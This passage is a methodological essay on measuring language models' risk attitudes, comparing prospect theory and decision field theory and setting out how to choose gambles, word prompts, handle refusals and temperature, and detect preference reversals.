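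A fair comparison of CPT and DFT needs gambles with the same CPT value but different spreads. A researcher can match the gambles without fitting any parameters, by adjusting the payoffs until the model chooses each gamble over the same sure amount half the time. This works even if the model is risk-averse. DFT also allows curved values, so the comparison needs to test whether spread has an effect that curved values alone cannot explain.

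### Other explanations for variable choices

The simplest alternative is the constant error mentioned earlier, where the chooser picks the worse option in, say, 10% of cases, however close the options are in value. With logistic noise, such mistakes are more common when the values are close.

A third possibility is that preferences themselves vary. A random-preference model draws new parameters for each answer, and the answer follows them exactly. Suppose the exponent of the value function is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The wide gamble beats $30 whenever the exponent is above 0.78, so the model predicts that it will be chosen 72% of the time. The narrow gamble beats $30 at every exponent in the range, so its predicted choice rate is 100%.

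Random preferences therefore resemble DFT in making the wide gamble less predictable. The coin example separates the two. Whatever the exponent, a chooser who values more money above less will prefer the gamble that pays $40 or $10 to the one that pays $39 or $9. Here are the predictions of all four accounts, with the first two based on expected value:

| | Wide gamble against $30 | Narrow gamble against $30 | Better gamble, same coin | Better gamble, separate coins |
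|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error of 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Logistic noise, β = 0.5 | 73% | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| Random exponent, 0.5 to 1.5 | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DFT, k = 2 | 62% | 88% | 100% | 55% |

People's choices probably vary for more than one reason. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, distinguish noise in preferences from noise in responses, such as logistic noise. People sometimes choose obviously worse options. Response noise alone predicts far more of these choices than people make, and preference noise alone predicts none.

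Their main concern is that a varying exponent combined with logistic noise can be mistaken for a risk attitude. In one example, a chooser picks between $5 for sure and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The chooser's exponent varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4, and its average of 0.9 is slightly risk-averse. With logistic noise added, the chooser takes the gamble 53% of the time and looks risk-seeking.

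The noise doesn't cancel out because the value difference is much larger at high exponents than at low ones. At a risk-seeking exponent of 1.4, the gamble's value is higher by 3.04, and the logistic rule gives a 95% chance of choosing it. At a risk-averse exponent of 0.4, the sure amount's value is higher by only 0.65, which still leaves a 34% chance of choosing the gamble.

Bhatia and Loomes then simulated choosers with both kinds of noise and fitted a model that allowed only for response noise. The estimated exponent was too high for strongly risk-averse choosers and too low for risk-neutral ones, who appeared risk-averse. When they varied the probability-weighting parameter instead, the estimate was too low at every value they tried, so choosers who on average treated probabilities accurately appeared to overweight small ones.

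Variable preferences can also distort comparisons between choosers. Bhatia and Loomes describe a man who takes the even chance of $10 in 53% of cases and a woman who takes it in 47%. If his preferences vary and hers don't, his average exponent could be 0.90 and hers 0.95, which would make him more risk-averse even though he gambles more often. The same could happen with two language models. A model might calculate expected value in some runs and argue for the safety of guaranteed money in others. A CPT fit with only logistic noise would estimate a single curvature for this mixture, and that estimate could differ from the average curvature across runs.

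### Can written reasoning stand for deliberation time?

DFT predicts decision times as well as choices. With k = 2, the simple version needs an average of 3.9 comparisons in pair 1 and 3.0 in pair 2. Language models have no natural equivalent of human response time, because their response time depends on hardware and answer length. The obvious substitute is the number of tokens a model writes before it chooses.

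If this substitute worked, reasoning should be about 30% longer in pair 1. But a model that simply calculates expected values might well reason longer in pair 2, where it has to average two payoffs, than in pair 1, where it only multiplies $40 by 0.8. Experiments on other tasks suggest that the length of reasoning depends mostly on how long the calculation is, rather than how difficult the decision is.

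Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, gave seven language models a series of letters, one at a time, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. A model can solve the task perfectly by keeping a running difference between the two counts, much as DFT keeps a running preference. They varied the number of letters from 20 to 60 and how close the two counts were. The amount of reasoning grew far more with the number of letters than with the closeness of the counts.

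The reasoning did improve the answers. When the models answered directly, the last few letters had by far the most influence, the first ones had a little and the middle ones had hardly any. These answers were, on average, about as accurate as an uninformed guess. When the models reasoned in writing first, all positions had nearly equal influence. In the reasoning that Xue and colleagues examined, the models recounted the letters, which suggests that they had not kept a usable total as the letters arrived. Fading memory could explain the strong influence of the last letters in direct answers, but not the slight advantage of the first letters over the middle ones.

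*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to fitting DFT. Players had to find the one button out of four that showed red 90% of the time; the others showed it 50% of the time. They pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then named their choice. Citing DFT as a precedent, the researchers fitted a model with a memory parameter that lets old evidence fade or early evidence dominate.

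Extended reasoning moved the language models towards human-like ways of accumulating evidence. After 15 rounds, the button GPT-5 named as its final answer had, on average, a 52% probability of being correct given the evidence without extended reasoning, and 80% with it. But using more tokens did not reliably bring more benefit. The model gpt-oss-20b used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens to choose which button to press and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final answer, yet reasoning improved its final answers more than its button choices.

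In these tasks, unlike in choices between gambles, the evidence comes from outside and there is a correct answer. In DFT, the chooser already has all the information, and the sequence of comparisons comes from shifting attention. Guiomar and colleagues also point out that a model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produces its answer. They found more direct support for their own model inside gpt-oss-20b, where patterns of activation tracked the round-by-round changes that the fitted model predicted. Finding that a language model's text mentions winning and losing in turn would not provide comparable support for DFT.

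### Can repeated samples stand for repeated trials?

In some respects, independent samples from a language model are better than repeated trials with people. A person may remember an earlier answer, get bored or learn from the first attempt, while a model starts each new conversation from the same state. But the runs may be too similar. When a model answers directly with a single letter, runs differ only in the random draw of that letter and not in any sequence of thoughts leading to it, so DFT can at most describe the resulting proportions.

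The threshold also loses its meaning for direct answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect on the formula as doubling k. The lower temperature would raise the proportions in our pairs from 62% to 73% and from 88% to 98%, even though the model had not deliberated any further. Fitted values of k can therefore be compared between models only at the same temperature, and even then they may not measure caution.

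Sampling written reasoning is closer to running repeated trials, because the text can differ from run to run and lead to different choices. This variation could come from shifting attention, as in DFT, from a change of method, as in random preferences, or from an arithmetic mistake.

More decisive answers don't necessarily mean a higher threshold either. In DFT, a higher threshold makes choices more consistent and more often correct. When Xue and colleagues let models play ten counting games in one conversation, with feedback after each decision, the models became more confident but performed worse.

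Some models' choices also show little variation for DFT to explain. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often several models took a gamble instead of a sure option. In one condition, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, took the gamble in 99.9% of trials when it had the higher expected value and 0.2% when it had the lower. The rates for the older GPT-4o-mini were much closer together, at 83% and 54%. These are averages over many different gambles, so they don't show how often a model would change its answer to the same question. But GPT-5-nano's rates are so close to 100% and 0% that its choices could show almost none of the effect of spread that DFT predicts.

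When the two options have equal expected values, d is zero, and the simple version of DFT predicts that the gamble will be chosen in 50% of trials, whatever the spread and the threshold. GPT-5-nano took the gamble in only 14% of these trials. It may calculate expected values and take the sure option in a tie. Curved values or an initial leaning towards the sure option could also explain the result, and so could loss aversion, since some of the gambles included losses. In another condition of the same study, the figure was 44%, so this preference for the sure option was not stable.

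### A test that would separate the explanations

No one appears to have published a fit of DFT or a similar accumulation model to a language model's choices between gambles, though one may exist. A first test could use the simple version, which calculates d and s from the payoffs and leaves only k to estimate. In the full theory, attention, memory and curvature can all vary, so many combinations of parameters could explain the same choices. In *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) could not reliably recover the attention parameter of a related model, even from simulated data.

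The test would start by offering the model the wide and narrow gambles, each against a range of sure amounts above and below $32. The researcher would ask each question many times independently at a fixed temperature, balancing the order of the options. The researcher would then adjust the wide gamble's prize until the model chose each gamble over the same sure amount half the time. The model's choice proportions must change gradually for this step to work, because the test can't distinguish the theories if the model switches abruptly from always taking the gamble to never taking it.

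Next, the researcher would lower and raise the sure amount by the same few dollars for both gambles. If the two gambles' choice proportions stayed equal, CPT with logistic noise would remain viable and DFT would lose its main advantage. If the wide gamble's proportions stayed closer to 50% at both the lower and higher sure amounts, a fixed value for each gamble could not explain the choices, but either DFT or random preferences still could.

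The two coin gambles would help decide between these explanations. The researcher would ask the model to choose between them in two versions, one with a shared coin and one with separate coins, keeping the wording otherwise as similar as possible. DFT predicts that the model will choose the better gamble less often when the coins are separate. If the model always chose the better gamble in both versions but still showed the effect of spread in the earlier questions, it would be more likely that its preferences vary from run to run, in which case a single fitted curvature would misdescribe them.

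## Choosing the gambles and collecting the answers

CPT and DFT both predict choice proportions, so a test of either depends on how a researcher obtains those proportions. A model's tendency to pick a particular answer letter, an earlier answer left in the conversation or a narrow set of gambles can each produce choices that look like a risk attitude.

### Ways to ask

The simplest format is a single pair of gambles. Researchers can tailor pairs to a specific prediction, as with the wide and narrow gambles above, but each pair yields only one proportion. Ge and colleagues used three pairs of described gambles, each in a gain version and a loss version. CPT ignores the order of the options, so they had only six distinct questions to estimate four parameters.

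An ordered choice list gets more out of related questions. The lists that Tanaka and colleagues published in 2010, which Jia and colleagues adapted, have 35 rows in three series. Wang and colleagues print them all, with amounts roughly double those in Jia's version. These are some of the rows:

| Series and row | Safer option, K | Riskier option, U |
|---|---|---|
| Series 1, row 1 | 30% chance of $40, otherwise $10 | 10% chance of $68, otherwise $5 |
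| Series 1, row 9 | same | 10% chance of $220, otherwise $5 |
| Series 1, row 10 | same | 10% chance of $300, otherwise $5 |
| Series 2, row 1 | 90% chance of $40, otherwise $30 | 70% chance of $54, otherwise $5 |
| Series 2, row 4 | same | 70% chance of $60, otherwise $5 |
| Series 2, row 13 | same | 70% chance of $110, otherwise $5 |
| Series 3, row 4 | win $1 or lose $4, even chances | win $30 or lose $16, even chances |
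| Series 3, row 5 | win $1 or lose $8, even chances | win $30 or lose $16, even chances |

Suppose a model takes K up to row 9 of Series 1 and U from row 10. If it treats probabilities accurately (γ = 1), the choice in row 9 means α is below 0.75, and the choice in row 10 means α is above 0.62. If γ is 0.61, the same two choices put α between 0.28 and 0.37. Series 2 separates these cases, because the model should switch to U between rows 3 and 5 if γ is 1, and at row 13 or 14 if γ is 0.61.

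Series 3 does the same for loss aversion. In row 4, U pays $29 more than K after a win and costs $12 more after a loss. In row 5, the extra gain is still $29, but the extra loss is only $8. With α = 1, a model that switches from K to U at row 5 has a λ between 29/12 and 29/8, or about 2.4 to 3.6. The probability weights cancel out, provided an even chance gets the same weight in gains and losses.

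The lists are too coarse in places to separate different preferences. With α = 1, every λ from 0.29 to 1.53 leads to a switch at row 2 of Series 3, so a model that weighs losses and gains equally gives the same answers there as one that weighs losses one and a half times as heavily. In Series 2, U already has the higher expected value in row 1 ($39.30 against $39), so risk-neutral and risk-seeking choosers both take U in every row.

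Jia and colleagues asked for one row number per list, which hid any inconsistency. Asking about each row separately can reveal choices that no single switching row could summarise. Wang and colleagues did this, as did *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which fits a choice rule that allows for occasional random answers. In a pilot for another part of their study, Wang and colleagues raised one option's chance of winning step by step, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct switched back and forth between the options several times.

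A compromise is to put all the questions into one numbered list. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* did this in one condition and told the models to treat each choice as independent. But a model still has its first nineteen answers in context when it writes the twentieth, and an instruction can't change that. Asking the questions together can affect the answers of even recent models. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens, an invented game currency, against sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. Asking the eleven questions together rather than in separate conversations changed Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.

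That design, which offers a fixed gamble against a series of sure amounts, measures a certainty equivalent through choices. It shows both where a model switches and how gradually. Its precision depends on the spacing between the sure amounts. Here the gamble's expected value is 10 tokens, which is also one of the sure amounts. A model that compares expected values and takes the sure amount in a tie will switch between 9 and 10, so its estimated certainty equivalent is about 9.5. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore treat 9.5 as risk-neutral. Someone who compared the estimate with 10 would report slight risk aversion. Leaving out the sure amount that equals the expected value avoids this problem.

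Researchers can also ask a model to state its certainty equivalent directly. This needs one answer per gamble instead of hundreds, but the model is then pricing gambles rather than choosing between them. Because of preference reversals, parameters fitted to stated prices may not predict choices.

In adaptive sampling, the model's last choice determines the next question. Zhu and colleagues used gambles that pay $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. After each choice, they kept the chosen gamble and paired it with another drawn at random, for 3,000 choices, shuffling the order and showing the model no history. Gambles that the model chooses more often stay in longer. If it picks gamble A over gamble B 75% of the time, A should turn up three times as often as B in the long run. The results map the model's preferences over all such gambles without assuming utility curvature or probability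 weighting.

The method assumes a particular rule for noisy choice, in which the odds of choosing A over B equal the ratio of their strengths. A model that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value would soon reach a near-certain $100, and its choices would reveal little else. The method therefore better suits models with noisy choices, like the small one Zhu and colleagues studied, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, than current models that switch abruptly from one option to the other. Because the payoffs are fixed and include no losses, it also can't measure loss aversion or responses to larger stakes.

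### Choosing the gambles

An evaluator who wants to fit CPT needs gambles with a wide range of probabilities. A chooser with α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61 values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $37, and so does a chooser with α = 0.70 who does not distort probabilities. But the first values a 10% chance of $100 at $15, while the second values it at $4. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even chances, so their certainty equivalents combine the effects of curvature and weighting. They warn that rare, extreme outcomes need separate study.

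The size of the payoffs matters too. Under CPT's value function, multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies the certainty equivalent by ten. But in Mikaelson and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 5's certainty equivalent was about 10% below the expected value for gambles worth $10 and 24% below it for gambles worth $10 million. No single exponent fits both results, so researchers should either keep to one range of stakes and report it, or test several.

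Measuring loss aversion requires gambles that mix gains and losses, because raising λ in a mixed gamble changes the balance between winning and losing and can reverse the preferred option. In a choice between two pure losses, λ multiplies both values, so the logistic rule responds only to the product of λ and β. A model with λ = 2 and β = 0.5 would give the same answers as one with λ = 1 and β = 1. Questions about pure gains can be used to estimate β, but only if the model is equally noisy about gains and losses. Ge and colleagues had no mixed gambles and fitted separate sensitivities for gains and losses instead.

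Most questions should be close to the point where the model switches from one option to the other, because a question that always gets the same answer only sets a limit on where that point is. Chen, Domingo and Hayes went furthest with this in *Evaluating Risk Preferences in GPT Models*. They wrote 380 problems by combining 19 probabilities with 20 sure amounts from −$10 to $10, and gave both options the same expected value in every problem. These problems clearly show the direction of a risk attitude, but a model that calculates expected values has no reason to prefer either option, so habits such as favouring one letter can decide its answer. They also don't show how choices change as one option's expected value rises above the other's. A ladder of questions that improves one option in steps, crossing the indifference point, shows both the direction of the risk attitude and how choices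 change.

A few questions should have an obvious answer. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reused questions from surveys in four cities. In the Dhaka survey, the chance of the better payoff rises row by row until the last row offers a choice between a certain 8 and a certain 20. A model that takes the 8 has probably not processed the amounts, and its other answers deserve little trust. But this row always comes last in a list that increasingly favours the riskier side, so a model could pass by following the trend. Scattering such checks among the other questions makes them harder to pass by accident.

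The gambles should also be unfamiliar, so that a model can't answer from memory. Ge and colleagues changed the numbers in classic problems, offering, for example, an 80% chance of $5,000 or a sure $3,500, but this doesn't show whether recall would have affected answers to the originals. To test that directly, researchers could ask both the famous question (an 80% chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000) and a disguised one with the same proportions (an 80% chance of $5,480 or a sure $4,110). CPT predicts the same preference in both. If a model took the sure amount only with the famous numbers, memory would be the most likely reason.

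Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, wrote new scenarios so that they would not be in the models' training data, and also posed the core decision in purely mathematical form. Comparing the two versions shows how much the story affects the models' choices. But a new story that uses numbers from existing problems may still be recognisable, and even with new numbers, a model may have learned the general lesson from textbooks that people like certainty.

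### Wording the prompt

Some models favour particular labels. Chen, Domingo and Hayes called their options F and J and assigned the letters at random. GPT-3.5 leaned towards J under all three of their wordings, while GPT-4o hardly did. Random assignment keeps this bias from being mistaken for a risk attitude but doesn't remove it. A model that always answered J would take the risky option half the time, and it would look indifferent between the options unless the researcher also tallied the letters.

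Wang and colleagues always called the safer option K. They shuffled the order of the 35 questions, but that can't balance the labels within each question, so a bias towards K would pass for risk aversion. The remedy is to ask each question in four versions, crossing the two labels with the two positions. (Swapping the contents of options A and B, as Ge and colleagues did, balances the bias but can't show whether the letter or the position caused it.)

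The rest of the wording needs to be varied too. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Gernand, 2026) used each of four scenarios in its original form, in two paraphrases, and in a mirrored version that turned gains into losses or the reverse. The paraphrases show how much phrasing alone shifts the answers, and a change of frame should shift them more. Mikaelson and colleagues tried 37 rewordings that kept the content the same, such as "5 in 10 times" for 50%, and 31 additions that shouldn't matter, such as a note that a financial advisor would review the answer.

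How much reasoning the models are allowed can affect the results more than any of this. Wang and colleagues told their open models not to reason and cut replies off after eight tokens. They let GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash reason but forbade them to calculate expected values. They wanted quick, intuitive answers like those people give in economic experiments, and they acknowledge that the limits may hold the models back. A researcher who can't see all of a model's reasoning also can't check that it followed the instruction not to calculate. If it did, its answers show only how it chooses without its usual method. Applying the ban to some models and not others also makes their parameters hard to compare.

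It also matters whether the reasoning comes before or after the answer. Ge and colleagues asked for a choice "plus one brief sentence for explanation". If a model writes the letter first, the explanation can't influence it, although the request for an explanation may. A prompt meant to test how reasoning affects a choice has to put the reasoning before the answer. Reasoning can't be turned off in several current models, so the practical course is to leave it at the provider's default setting and report that setting.

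The stakes are nearly always imaginary. Mikaelson and colleagues tried to make them matter by telling models that the number of tokens they finished with would determine, for example, how much computing hardware they received. Where this had a clear effect, it usually made models more cautious, but nobody knows whether a model treats such a promise as real. A prompt should at least specify who receives the payoff. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent for the 20-token gamble was 9.6 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.8 when it chose for a person.

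### The model's own choice or a person's

In the version for a person, Mikaelson and colleagues asked the model to estimate what the user would prefer. That is partly a prediction, which can differ from the model's own choice. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared the two using 9,831 gamble problems that people had already answered. They asked models to predict one person's choice, predict the share of people choosing each option, and make the choice themselves.

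When the models reasoned first, it made little difference whether they predicted people's choices or made their own. GPT-4o's predictions of individual people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, and its own choices had a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. GPT-4o apparently predicted people's choices as if they calculated much as it did. When Liu and colleagues prompted it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers became less rational and closer to the choices people made.

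These models are now old, and later studies have had mixed results. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, sex, education, income and city of real survey participants and asked for the answers such a person would give. Both models were more risk-averse than the participants, possibly in part because the instructions told them to weigh expected income against potential risks. Mikaelson and colleagues tested nine newer models. Five were more cautious for a person than for themselves, and the other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no meaningful difference.

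An evaluator should ask the model plainly which gamble it would choose, without giving it a persona, and ask separately which it predicts people would choose. If both sets of answers lead to the same parameters, the fit alone can't show whether those parameters describe the model's own attitude to risk or its beliefs about people's.

### Collecting and counting the answers

Each answer should come from a new conversation. Wang and colleagues kept earlier choices in the prompt (10 according to their settings table, up to 15 according to their text) to imitate a human session. An early run of K answers could then make the model more likely to answer K again. If so, their 256 repeats per question would carry less information than 256 independent answers, and their confidence intervals, which assume independence, would be too narrow.

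For independent answers, the standard error of a choice proportion p after n repeats is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model's true probability of choosing an option is 0.8, the standard error of the measured proportion is 0.13 with 10 repeats, 0.06 with 50 and 0.025 with 256. With 10 repeats, the model would choose that option every time in 11% of cases, and so appear to have no variation in its choices, and would choose it six times or fewer in another 12%. Ge and colleagues found that going from 10 to 50 repeats hardly changed their results, but those were mostly averages over many questions. Studies that interpret individual proportions, or how gradually a model switches between options, need at least 50 repeats. Even 50 identical answers are compatible with a true probability of 0.94.

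Repeating a question is wasteful if the answer never varies. Liu and colleagues tested models on 1,000 randomly chosen problems and found that, when the models reasoned, they gave identical answers every time, even at a temperature of 0.7. One answer per problem was therefore enough. For such a model, the extra queries are better used on more gambles and a finer ladder. A temperature of 0 would hide which models give varying answers.

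For models that answer directly, researchers can read the probabilities of the two labels instead of sampling answers, as Zhu and colleagues did with "A" and "B". This removes sampling error, but researchers must then rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose A has a probability of 0.03, B has 0.01 and other words share the remaining 0.96. After rescaling, A has a probability of 75%, although the model would have answered with either letter only 4% of the time. Researchers should therefore report the combined probability of the two labels before rescaling.

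Ge and colleagues excluded replies that contained no choice and calculated proportions from the rest. These proportions are reliable only if whether a model answers is unrelated to what it would choose. Suppose a model would take the gamble in 60 of 100 runs but refuses to answer in half of those 60. The remaining answers show 30 gambles and 40 sure amounts, so the model appears to take the gamble only 43% of the time. Counting every refusal first as a sure choice and then as a gamble gives a range of 30% to 60%, which includes the true 60%.

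Refusals can depend on details of the prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. It refused up to a third of calls even for some gambles presented without a story. A limit on reply length can cause a similar bias by cutting off more replies to questions that take more reasoning.

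When a model is nearly indifferent between two gambles, a forced choice may also reflect habit rather than preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of the values that models express, compared forced choices with a version that also allowed "equal preference" and "depends". The logistic rule does not account for these replies, so a small separate run should offer them to show where a proportion of 50% reflects indifference.

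### A specification

The design below would take about 16,100 calls per model, compared with the 8,960 that Wang and colleagues made for each condition. It uses 22 ladders, each varying one amount. "Four versions" means both labels in both positions.

| Part | What to run |
|---|---|
| Gains | A 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% chance of $130, otherwise $0 or otherwise $50, each against sure amounts (10 ladders) |
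| Losses | The same with every sign reversed (10 ladders) |
| Mixed | An even chance of winning $130 or losing $20 to $200, against $0; the same with a $47 prize and losses of $7 to $70 (2 ladders) |
| First pass | 10 evenly spaced amounts per ladder, none of which makes the expected values equal; four versions, 2 answers each |
| Second pass | 5 new amounts across the range where the majority choice changes; four versions, 13 answers each, so 52 per question |
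| Checks | 10 pairs with a dominated option, 20 answers each; the famous $4,000 question and its disguised version, 52 each |
| New gambles for testing predictions | 20 pairs with three payoffs per gamble, left out of the fitting, 52 answers each |
| Wording | Second pass of 3 gain ladders in two paraphrases |
| Predicted choices | Second pass of all ladders, asking what a typical person would choose |
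| Prompt | "Choose between option F and option J for yourself. The money is imaginary. You may reason first. End with a line containing only F or J." |
| Settings | New conversation for every call, random question order, temperature 1 where adjustable, default reasoning, a length limit that pilot replies never reach |
| Records | Model version, date, settings, full prompt and reply; refusals and unreadable replies counted separately for each question and version |

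## Measuring variability and inconsistency

The specification above yields 52 answers to each question, 13 in each of four versions. A model that takes the gamble in 60% of them may be giving different answers to identical prompts. It may also favour whichever option comes first. Its choices may even contradict its other answers, for example if it usually takes the gamble but prices it below the sure amount. A fit whose only noise parameter is sensitivity treats all of this as random noise, so researchers should measure each kind of inconsistency before fitting anything.

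### Identical and equivalent prompts

For identical prompts, a simple measure is the disagreement rate, the probability that two independent answers differ. If the model takes the gamble with probability p, then

disagreement rate = 2 × p × (1 − p)

If a model takes a gamble with probability p, two independent answers to the same question differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This rate is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and 0.5 for one that is equally likely to give either. Using a measured proportion for p makes the rate too low on average, which multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects, where n is the number of repeats. If a model takes the gamble in eight of ten answers, the corrected rate is 0.36 instead of 0.32.

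For two versions of a prompt that should get the same answer, the measure is the shift between their choice proportions:

d = p₁ − p₂

Suppose a model takes the gamble 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second. The average is 60%, and the disagreement rate for the pooled answers is 0.48, almost that of a coin flip. But the rate is only 0.18 when the gamble comes first and 0.42 when it comes second, an average of 0.30. The remaining 0.18 comes entirely from the order of the options. With equally many answers per version,

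pooled disagreement = average disagreement within versions + d²/2

(With more than two versions, twice the variance of their proportions replaces d²/2.)

The model has a strong tendency to take the first option and a moderate preference for the gamble, but the 60% average alone would suggest that it is close to indifferent. The average also understates the preference for the gamble if order adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), as in a logistic rule with a head start. The log-odds are 2.20 for 90% and −0.85 for 30%. Their midpoint is 0.68, which corresponds to a choice proportion of 66% without the head start.

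Small shifts need many answers. The standard error of d is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With 26 answers in each order, the standard error of d is 0.11 in the example, so a shift of 0.60 is far larger than chance would explain. If both proportions are near 50%, the standard error is 0.14, and a shift of 0.25 on a single question could easily be due to chance. Averaging d over many questions, with its sign, can reveal a smaller but consistent lean towards the first option. Averaging the size of d without its sign is misleading because chance alone makes it positive. With 26 answers in each order and both proportions near 50%, that average would be about 0.11 even if order had no effect.

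The same formula applies to changes in wording. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates from models' choices how much they would pay for particular features. Smaller models often had a strong order bias, and paraphrasing the questions made the estimates vary widely.

Switching between gain and loss frames needs more care because both versions must describe the same outcomes. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) changes a medical question from "100 individuals are saved" to "200 individuals die", which are equivalent only if 300 people are at risk. Even when the outcomes are equivalent, a change in the model's choice doesn't by itself contradict cumulative prospect theory (CPT), because the new frame may have moved the reference point.

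### What temperature does to a choice proportion

For a one-word answer, the effect of temperature described earlier amounts to dividing the log-odds:

log-odds at temperature T = log-odds at temperature 1, divided by T

A choice proportion of 73% at temperature 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the log-odds, which raises the odds to 7.3 to 1 and the proportion to 88%. A logistic fit to the same model's choices would then give twice the sensitivity, with the same curvature and loss aversion.

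Temperature also changes the order effect. The 90% and 30% in the example above become 99% and 16% at a temperature of 0.5, and 100% and 0% at a temperature of 0. At 0, the model gives the same answer every time it sees the same prompt, yet the average over both orders is 50%, which looks like indifference.

This rule can fail when the model reasons before it answers. Suppose its reasoning has three possible openings. At temperature 1, one has a probability of 40% and always leads to the sure amount, while the other two have a probability of 30% each and always lead to the gamble, so the model takes the gamble 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the first opening becomes more common and the model takes the gamble 53% of the time. At temperature 0, the model always uses the first opening and never takes the gamble. Lowering the temperature has reversed the majority choice, which can't happen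 with a one-word answer.

Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, tested how temperature affects answers that follow written reasoning. "Quantal response" is the economists' name for choosing by a logistic rule. GPT-4o-mini read about two boxes with known mixtures of red and blue balls and learned how likely each box was to be selected. It then learned the colour of one ball from the selected box, wrote a short calculation and named the box. The researchers used 400 scenarios and asked about each one 20 times at each of three temperatures. They scored a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as −1, so the logistic rule becomes

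P(left box) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β(2q − 1)))

where q is the true probability that the ball came from the left box. The fitted sensitivity β was effectively infinite at a temperature of 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1. (An appendix table gives 26.49 and 17.86, twice these values, probably because it includes the factor of 2 from the formula.) If the left box has a 55% chance of being the right answer, the fitted curves predict that the model will name it 86% of the time at temperature 1 and 93% at 0.5.

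Halving the temperature therefore raised sensitivity by a factor of about 1.5, whereas sensitivity doubles for one-word answers. The standard errors are large enough that it could have doubled here too. Huang and colleagues conclude that language models follow quantal response, but their test mainly shows that the answers became more random as temperature rose, and they fitted no alternative, such as a constant error rate. They also added a mirror image of every data point, with left and right exchanged, which forces the curve through 50% and would hide any tendency to name the left box.

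*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) used harder tasks with no answer key. Subjective expected utility is expected utility calculated with the chooser's own beliefs about probabilities. Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decided which insurance claims to investigate and which urn gambles to take. The gambles paid between $0 and $3, and some had partly unknown odds. Each model first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble, then chose among two to four of them. It made about 300 choices per task at each of five temperatures.

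Helzner estimated beliefs, utilities and sensitivity together. The table shows how much the fitted sensitivity changed per unit of temperature, with 90% intervals:

| | Insurance claims | Urn gambles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

Higher temperatures made GPT-4o less sensitive in both tasks. The results for Claude are inconclusive. Helzner calculates that the insurance study could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or more for Claude, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

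GPT-4o's decline was also smaller than the one-word rule implies. In the urn task, its sensitivity was 110 at a temperature of 0, 107 at 0.3 and 52 at 1.5. Dividing the log-odds by temperature would make sensitivity five times as high at 0.3 as at 1.5, but it was only about twice as high. One likely reason is that every choice the fitted model cannot explain lowers the sensitivity estimate. Each problem appeared in three orders, so a language model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt but changed its choice with the order would still look noisy. Temperature could also have affected both the written assessments and the final choices. Helzner therefore uses the numbers only to compare conditions within the same design and warns against ranking models by them.

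### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

A language model can answer each question the same way every time and still contradict itself across different kinds of question, such as choosing between gambles and pricing them. For example, an 80% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $32 are both worth $8 on average. In experiments since the 1970s, many people offered gambles like these have chosen the safer one but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize, a pattern called preference reversal. One explanation is that choosing draws attention to the probability of winning, while naming a price in dollars draws attention to the prize.

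A 2026 forum post describes an experiment on whether language models choose one gamble but set a higher selling price on the other. Its author calls the accompanying preprint very much a work in progress. The experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 on 28 pairs of a P and a D gamble. In some pairs the expected values were nearly equal, and in others one gamble was modestly better. Another eight pairs contained a dominated gamble. For each pair, the model chose between the gambles in one conversation and named a selling price for each gamble in two others. The experiment made 25,920 calls in total, using three prompt formats, the lowest and highest reasoning settings, and ten answers per question.

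Let c be the share of choices that go to P, and v the probability that a price for P exceeds a price for D, with ties split evenly. The inconsistency rate is then

c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × v

The first term covers the classic reversal, choosing P but pricing D higher, and the second covers choosing D but pricing P higher. Suppose a model chooses P 80% of the time. It prices D higher 60% of the time, prices P higher 30% of the time, and prices them equally the other 10%. Half of the ties count toward v, so v is 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. The rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

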